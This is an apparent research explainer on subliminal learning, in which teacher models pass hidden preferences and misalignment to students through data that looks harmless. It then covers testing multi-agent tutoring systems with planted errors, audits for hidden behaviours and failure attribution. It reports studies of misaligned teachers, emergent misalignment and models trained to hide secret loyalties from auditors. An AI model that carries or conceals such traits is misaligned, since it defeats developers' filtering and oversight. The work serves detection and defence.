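Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that also covers prompted teachers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" causes in these activations. When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote the numbers used as training data, students acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the shift to a teacher with no such prompt was enough to pass the preference on. Training produced a similar shift in the student, and undoing that shift removed over half of the trait.

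This would explain why some traits transfer and others don't. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. Steering could never make the model prefer four of them, and preferences for those four did not transfer. It would also explain why a shared base model helps. A vector that makes one model prefer cats has side effects on the numbers it writes, but in a model with a different internal layout, those side effects would not be linked to cats.

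A single steering vector explains only part of what a student learns from its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, and its student partly learned to do so from unrelated text. On familiar inputs, the best steering vector they could find explained 39% of the variation, compared with 38% for the student. On inputs outside the usual range, the vector explained only 11%, compared with 29% for the student.

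Researchers also disagree about where in the data the signal is. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to the few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would continue a list differently. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. These produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Where the signal is probably differs between models.

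### The dispute over LoRA

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, the method researchers usually use to fine-tune the student models. LoRA trains a small add-on whose size depends on its rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and weak at very low or high ones. When they trained all the weights, transfer disappeared. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, and reported that transfer required an optimiser like Adam.

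Feng and colleagues replied that these students had the wrong settings or too little data. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a strong preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, the preference passed strongly at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent also worked with enough different examples. Tang and colleagues independently got transfer in a small model using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together.

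LoRA makes subliminal learning easier but isn't necessary for it. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly while the student still wrote sensibly, so their figures show what can happen more than what typically happens.

A teacher's preference seems to pass to a student most strongly when the student has less freedom to fit the data. A student with many trainable weights and few examples can memorise the lists. With fewer trainable weights or more examples, it is easier to find a simple change that fits all the lists at once, and adopting the teacher's preference may be such a change. Consistent with this, penalties that kept the student close to its original weights made the transfer stronger. In high-rank students, which have more trainable weights, training on 10,000 lists 40 times produced less transfer than training on 25,800 lists twice.

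Nief and colleagues also found that the trait may appear only when the student's prompt resembles the one used in training. They trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student's answers mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's usual one. Feng and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so their results neither support nor contradict this finding.

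### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues failed to pass the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, which suggested that a student would not pick up a teacher's traits if the two had different base models. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models whose training histories are public, so they could change the starting weights and the training data separately. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on lists from unbiased models.

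| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are above chance, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base, but it is far weaker without one. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability. Feng and colleagues also found that a preference passed through numbers transferred only weakly between model families.

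Having different base models matters less when the student sees the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary text and match a biased teacher's probabilities at each token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 pairs, it passed more strongly than from a teacher with the student's own base. Much of this signal is less hidden than it seems, because the probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains none. In tests that used only the teacher's likeliest tokens, removing animal names from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it between two Pythia models of different sizes.

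Preferences can also pass between model families through ordinary prose. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference for, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions, and filters and a language-model judge removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. Unrelated models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found faint traces of the preference in the data that people and language-model judges could often detect. These traces probably explain why preferences pass between families more easily through prose than through numbers.

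### Labels, scores and distillation

A tutor may only choose between a student's answers, without writing any of the training text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge of this kind. A neutral Qwen student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge, another copy of the same model, computed how much more probable each list became when the judge's own prompt said that it loved cats. The list with the largest increase became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest the rejected answer.

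Training on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats, and reversing the labels lowered it. The effect was weakest for pandas. Each label is a single choice between two lists, so very little information can be enough to pass on a preference. But comparing a biased judge with a neutral one isolates the bias, whereas an ordinary judge's labels would mix it with all the judge's other preferences.

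In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), student models wrote numbers or invented words and received one score for each attempt, based on how probable the text was according to a judge model biased towards one animal. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, 17 showed reliable transfer of the bias. The effect was typically small, changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and often did not change the student's answers. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourites. They also detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. The students had only one to two billion weights, so larger models could behave differently.

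Askin and colleagues ran the most worrying experiment for peer tutoring. They made teachers misaligned by training each on one kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice, and then used them to train students with the same base model. Some students imitated the teacher's answers, and others also matched its probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the students wrote every answer themselves and the teacher only gave its probability for each token. The training prompts were either harmless requests on many subjects or mathematics problems. The table gives the share of a Llama student's answers to medical and sports questions that were coherent but misaligned.

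| How the student trained | General requests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| On the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On the teacher's answers and probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On its own answers, with the teacher's probabilities | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The original model scored 6.7% and the teachers 83.3%. A filter had removed any misaligned answers the teachers wrote to general requests. The students may still have learned some misalignment fairly directly, since a teacher that favours bad advice will give harmful wording a higher probability when it processes an answer about health. This is less likely with mathematics, and misalignment rose much less in the students trained on it, even though they trained on more examples.

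To separate the teacher's influence from the text's, Askin and colleagues had one misaligned model write the answers and another, the teacher, supply the probabilities. The student took after the teacher. With a teacher misaligned in medical tutoring, the student's average misalignment rate was 52.8% when trained on the teacher's own answers and 51.7% when trained on answers by a model misaligned in sports summaries. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 12.8%. Training a student on its own writing is therefore unsafe if a misaligned model grades that writing.

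Written critiques have been tested less directly. Askin and colleagues' general requests mix tutoring and critique with advice and summaries, so the results don't show how much a critique alone can pass on. In OPCoD, the students share one base, and each learns from a copy of itself that has read a peer's comment. Feng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to this kind of self-distillation. To reach the student, a peer's trait would first have to change the copy's probabilities through the comment, which is a narrower route than the peer supplying the probabilities itself.

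### Visible errors and emergent misalignment

Subliminal learning differs from ordinary imitation, in which the mistake a student learns is visible in the training data. If a tutor's solutions count every vibration of a molecule at full value, a student trained on them will probably do the same, and a chemist could find the cause by checking the solutions.

In emergent misalignment, a reviewer can also see the bad examples in the training data, but might not predict how broadly they will change the student's behavior. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then endorsed extremist politics and rule by AI in conversations unrelated to programming.

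Askin and colleagues found that this kind of misalignment spreads more readily across subjects than across tasks. After training on bad medical tutoring, for example, a model is more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write bad medical summaries. A developer who finds that a model tutors badly in one subject should therefore check its tutoring in other subjects before checking other tasks.

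The two effects can occur in sequence, as they did in Askin and colleagues' experiment. Narrow bad data made the teacher broadly misaligned, and the teacher then passed some of that misalignment to the student through answers that looked harmless. A reviewer of the student's training data would not have seen the original bad examples.

### What a developer can do

Filtering is still worthwhile, because it removes visible errors and examples that cause emergent misalignment. But the number experiments show that a trait can survive a filter that leaves only digits. Askin and colleagues also tried filtering during on-policy distillation. They discarded 15% to 20% of the student's answers before the answers could affect its weights, and the student became as misaligned as it did without the filter.

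The evidence for choosing a teacher with a different base model is stronger when the student receives only the teacher's text or scores. The choice is much less reliable when the student matches the teacher's probabilities or trains on prose with faint cues. It also fits the earlier advice to pair models whose mistakes differ. If a method requires two models with the same base, as OPCoD does, developers should treat a hidden trait in either model as a risk to both.

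Rewriting training data to stop traits from passing between models has given mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling numbers or paraphrasing text destroyed the signal, but Askin and colleagues cite others in which paraphrased data still passed traits on. Shuffling would also make a critique useless. Schrodi and colleagues removed the effect by leaving out the tokens at which teachers with different biases diverge, but a developer must know which biases to compare to find those tokens.

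Changing how the student trains can backfire. Full fine-tuning on a small dataset seems to limit subliminal learning, but the protection disappears as the dataset grows. Penalties that keep a model close to its original behaviour can help stop emergent misalignment from spreading, yet they strengthened subliminal learning in Feng and colleagues' experiments. A new system prompt may only hide the trait until someone uses the old one, so the student needs testing under both its training prompt and the one it will have in use. A method called liminal training has reduced the effect in small language models, but with little evidence so far.

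Training with an aligned teacher can repair some of the damage. Askin and colleagues took students misaligned by narrow bad data and trained them on general requests with an aligned teacher. All three training methods brought misalignment close to its level before the bad training. These students had learned their bad behaviour from visible examples, so the result is only indirect evidence about traits acquired subliminally. The method also requires a teacher that the developer has good reason to trust.

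Because the data may look clean, the developer needs a record of where the teacher came from. Testing the teacher cannot fully replace that record, because two teachers can give similar answers in a test and still affect their students differently. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that described bears as people's favourite animal. When these statements were moved from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher's preference for bears stayed about as strong, but its student picked up much less of it. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the student's.

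Here is an invented record for a set of chemistry answers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | Chemistry model, version 3, with its full system prompt |
| Base of that model | Qwen3-8B |
| What that model trained on | Worked solutions by GPT-5-mini, then comments from physics model, version 2 |
| Who scored or chose the answers | Physics model, version 2 |
| What the student receives | The text only, without probabilities |
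| Base of the student | Qwen3-8B |

The physics model selected which answers to keep, and it had earlier helped train the model that wrote them. Any hidden trait it has could therefore reach the student in two ways. A record that lists only which model wrote each answer would omit the physics model, because it wrote none of them.

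## Testing the system and tracing an error to its source

The developer first checks whether tutoring helped at all, then plants a known error to see how far it spreads. After each round of training, the developer also looks for changes outside the taught subject. If one of these tests reveals a problem, a record of who wrote and scored the training data can help the developer trace it to a faulty tutor.

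### Comparing each student before and after

Each student should answer the same held-out questions before and after tutoring. Suppose a student gets 120 of 200 questions right at first, and tutoring then fixes 18 wrong answers but breaks 7 right ones. The student now gets 131 right, a net gain of 11 answers, or 5.5 percentage points.

An exact paired test, also known as McNemar's exact test, uses only the 25 answers that changed. If tutoring made no difference to accuracy, each change would be as likely to be a break as a fix, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7, in either direction, is

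p = 2 × [C(25, 0) + C(25, 1) + … + C(25, 7)] / 2²⁵ = 0.043

where C(25, k) is the number of ways in which k of the 25 changes can be breaks. This is just below the usual limit of 0.05. If one of the fixed answers had stayed wrong, p would be 0.064, and if one fix had been a break, it would be 0.11. It is more informative to give a range for the gain, which here runs from about 0.7 to 10.3 points (a 95% interval). With the same proportions on 1,000 questions, the range would narrow to between 3.3 and 7.7 points.

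The pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the developer treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, p would be about 0.25, and the gain would look like noise.

The test accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs, which changed scores by several points in Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments. Becker and colleagues repeated some of their debates with different random seeds and averaged the results for each question before comparing conditions question by question. A developer can do the same with several training runs. Testing after every round also creates false alarms. Over ten independent tests, a useless tutor has a 40% chance of producing at least one result with p below 0.05, so an important result needs confirmation on new questions.

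The same paired test can compare the tutored student with a baseline in which the student works alone with the same number of tokens. Suppose the baseline gets 127 questions right and the tutored student gets 131. If only the tutored student is right on 14 questions and only the baseline on 10, p is 0.54, so the test gives no good evidence that tutoring is a better use of the tokens.

The baseline should be tested on the same kind of task as the system, because whether a team outperforms a single agent can depend on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents that had the same token budget. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 63.1% and single agents scored 34.9%. On a planning game, these teams scored 28.2% and single agents scored 56.8%.

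### Planting a known error

A good average score doesn't show what happens when one agent makes an error and the others accept it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to study by waiting for them to happen. A developer can instead plant an error in a test copy of the system. For example, one chemistry agent's notes could give the gas constant as 8.413 instead of 8.314, a wrong value that is easy to search for in messages and files. The developer runs the same tasks with and without the error, then records how many other agents use the wrong value, how many rounds it lasts and whether any agent corrects it. The count includes agents that calculate with the value without mentioning it, but not agents that mention it only to reject it.

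The comparison should also include harmless text of the same length. When Becker and colleagues gave a single model a false passage about the question, its accuracy fell by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages and filler usually changed accuracy by at most 6 points, so the false content caused most of the drop. The developer should also check that the first agent adopts the planted error, because otherwise the test provides no information about its peers. Even when the passages were chosen to be misleading, the misinformed agent gave the intended wrong answer in only 30% to 64% of first turns.

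*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind on six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and put errors in a fifth of the lines. Average scores fell by 23.7 points in linear teams, where each agent hands its work to the next, and by 10.5 points in flat teams, where all agents talk to one another. The drop was only 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent compares the others' work.

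This ranking held for both models and both ways of planting errors. But only two systems of each kind were tested, and they also differed in prompts and number of agents. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2%), so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

Huang and colleagues measured the team's final score, which may not show what happened to the error. Sometimes a planted error improved the result because another agent noticed it and asked for a repair that also removed an older mistake. In other cases, agents accepted faulty code just because a comment in it claimed that someone had already corrected the bug.

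Huang and colleagues also tested a defence on a linear team of three programming agents. A faulty coder reduced the team's score from 76.2% to 43.3%. When the researchers told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector to check all messages, the score rose to 75.0%, recovering 96% of the loss. A real system would need extra computation to check every message this way.

### How errors grow in different teams

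Kim and colleagues tried to measure how errors grow without planting errors themselves. They ran 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. Agents in decentralised teams debated with one another, those in centralised teams reported to a coordinator, and those in hybrid teams did both. The table gives averages over all the tasks. Its third column is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, calculated from the success rates.

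| Structure | Success | Relative error rate | Trace-level factor | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The trace-level factor is an estimate, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent teams had a factor of 17.2 but failed only 1.18 times as often as single agents. Agents in those teams never read one another's work, so the factor can't measure errors passing between them. It also had no significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the teams. The results do suggest that teams do worse when they merely join their members' outputs together than when they compare them.

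In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a planted error from agent to agent. They put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and counted the agents that repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, every agent eventually did so, even in teams that included a reviewer. In two frameworks with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

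Xie and colleagues fitted a simple model to the spread. If each misinformed peer persuades an agent with probability β in a round, and the agent reads k such peers, then

probability of adopting the error = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

In teams where all the agents read one another, β was 0.37, so an agent with one misinformed peer had a 37% chance of adopting the error in a given round, and an agent with three had a 75% chance. The chance of dropping the error in a round was 2.5%. These figures probably exaggerate the danger of an ordinary mistake, because agents tend to trust their instructions. When the researchers put a plain false claim into a message instead, it reached the final result in at most 12% of runs in most settings.

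### How long the error lasts

After the error has spread, the developer can remove the agent that introduced it and let the others continue. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 540 invented claims in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. Their agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and searched a simulated web where they could also publish articles. A few agents promoted each claim, and in the worst case 96% of the others accepted it. When the promoters stopped but their articles remained, acceptance barely declined. Claims also spread widely when the other agents could not publish articles.

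Corrections helped more than removing the source. The most effective one reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%, and refuting a specific claim worked better than general advice to be careful. But no correction removed the belief completely, so a developer should keep measuring acceptance after the first agent has corrected the error. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that agents that relied only on shared memory almost always repeated a false belief if nothing in that memory contradicted it.

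Correcting an error early leaves less contaminated work to fix. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, and one at the sixth step came after 3.9 rounds. This shows only that more of the agents' work already depended on the error, not that the agents had become more stubborn. After a repair, the developer should plant the same error again. *AgentCheck* (2026) makes this possible for agents that use tools.

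### Testing behaviour outside the taught subject

After each training round, the developer should test the new weights against the previous ones on subjects other than the one taught, and on general behaviour such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Testing only the taught subject would miss damage like the loss of tool use after Adhinarta and colleagues' physics training.

Detecting rare behaviour takes many test prompts. If a trait appears in 1% of answers, 100 prompts have only a 63% chance of showing it at least once, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. This assumes that the prompts can trigger the trait. The student in the previous section answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, so a test without such names would miss the problem.

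An audit searches for behaviour that nobody has described to the auditor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing methods on 56 purpose-built models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to admit it when asked. An investigator agent examined the models with various tools, and the most effective tools used other models to write diverse prompts.

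The audits' success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Behaviour learned from synthetic documents was easier to find than behaviour learned from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made behaviour harder still to find. A tutor's worked answers are closer to demonstrations, so a trait learned from a tutor may be among the harder ones to find. It may also be fainter than a trait implanted by researchers. A clean audit therefore doesn't prove that the student has no hidden trait.

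*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a small part of the model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, which can bring out hidden behaviour without the prompt that normally triggers it. The method worked in controlled tests, but no one has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

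When a team gives a wrong answer, the developer needs to know where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by asking what would have happened if one step had been right. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An error at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

where the later steps follow from the corrected one. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. Suppose a student confuses two units at step 3 and its tutor approves the work at step 5. Correcting either step might save the answer, but the definition blames only the student. A developer who wants to judge the tutor should therefore also record the errors it failed to catch.

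Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The researchers then had language models look for the error by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half more likely to contain it. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step where the error occurred.

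Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step because there are fewer agents than steps. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of failures on the harder part of Who&When but the right step in only 6.9%, so a model can evidently blame the right agent for the wrong reason.

Newer methods train models for this task. *StepFinder* (2026) reports more than three times the step accuracy of a language model reading step by step on the harder part of Who&When, although that baseline was low. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports better step accuracy than its competitors, but it names the wrong agent more often on some long logs. *ASCon* (2026) reached 81.6% accuracy for agents and 63.9% for steps, but mainly on a different set of failures, so its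 scores don't show how much methods have improved since Zhang and colleagues.

Step accuracy can also look high for a trivial reason. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their customer-service data. In most of these failures, the agent had simply given up, and the label went to the point where it did so. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. They therefore propose to report

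lift = method's accuracy − accuracy of the best rule that uses only a step's position

If blaming the last step is right 67% of the time, a method with 70% accuracy has a lift of only three points.

Some failures produce no error message, so the developer has to find them before tracing their source. Naagarajan and Streif scored each run by how far the model's internal activations were from those in successful runs. When they compared a random failed run with a random successful one, the failed run scored higher 79% of the time. A language model reading the transcripts did no better than chance. When failures are rare, most flagged runs will still be successful, so such scores are best for choosing which runs to review first.

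Knowing the common kinds of failure can narrow the search. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, describes 14 of them. Kim and colleagues group these into problems with the specification, with coordination between agents, and with verification. In tutoring, the student might not know which units to use, might misread a critique, or might have its wrong answer approved by a tutor that didn't check it. These problems need different repairs, and replacing the tutor would probably help only with the last.

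For now, a developer should treat the messages that automatic attribution flags as possible sources of the error. To check one, the developer can restart the run just before that message, replace it and let the agents continue. Each version of the message needs several runs, because a single run might succeed by luck.

### What to record and when to undo it

Replaying a run requires a more detailed record than the list of data sources in the previous section. For each correction, the log should record the tutor and student, their exact versions and prompts, the text the student read, and whether the student changed its answer. For each training round, it should include the data, settings, random seed, test results, and the weights before and after. Saving the LoRA adapter from each round takes little space.

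Xie and colleagues propose a more detailed record of claims. Their software splits each message into single claims and records who made each one and when, which other claims support or contradict it, and whether anyone has confirmed it. It can also build this record from old logs. The developer can follow a false claim through several rewordings, as long as the software recognises them as the same claim.

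Removing a tutor doesn't undo what its students have learned. If a lesson is in a student's weights, the developer has to return to an earlier version and repeat the later rounds without the bad data. Other models that trained on this student's answers may need the same treatment. If the lesson is in a shared note, the developer has to delete every copy and summary of it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes such deletion as an open problem, because memory systems still offer few guarantees that it reaches every derived copy.

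The developer should set the limits for action before training starts. These are reasonable rules to begin with:

| Test result | Action |
|---|---|
| The student no longer beats its equal-cost baseline on new questions | Stop tutoring and keep the last good version |
| A skill or behaviour outside the subject falls below its limit | Return to the weights from before the round |
| A planted error reaches most of the agents | Stop sharing until a new check contains it |
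| Replays trace repeated errors to one tutor | Remove the tutor and repair every student it taught |

### An error traced through two students

In this invented case, version 3 of a physics model tutors chemistry student A, and A's answers later help to train student B. A's test after the fourth round gives the result from the start of this section: A corrected 18 answers but got 7 wrong that it had previously gotten right. In five of those 7, A counts every vibration of a molecule at full value when calculating its heat capacity. A makes the same mistake with an empty prompt, so the error is in its weights.

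The log for the fourth round contains 640 critiques. Of these, 22 recommend the wrong rule, and version 3 wrote all 22. The developer restores A's weights from the third round and repeats the fourth round with and without those 22, using the same settings. On 50 new heat-capacity questions, A gets 19 right after training on all the critiques and 41 right after training without the 22. It got 40 right before the round. A second pair of runs gives nearly the same result, so the developer keeps the version trained without the bad critiques and removes version 3 as a tutor.

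B has trained on 300 answers that A gave after the fourth round, and nine of them use the wrong rule. The developer restores B's earlier weights and retrains it on answers from the repaired A. A search of the shared notes finds the wrong rule in one note and two copies of it, and the developer deletes all three.

The original 200 questions helped find the fault, so they are no longer an independent test of the repair. On 200 new questions, the repaired A is right and its equal-cost baseline wrong on 24, while the reverse is true on 9. A therefore leads by 7.5 percentage points (p = 0.014). The developer adds the 50 heat-capacity questions to the test that every new tutor must pass. Version 3 gets 18 of the 50 right and remains excluded.
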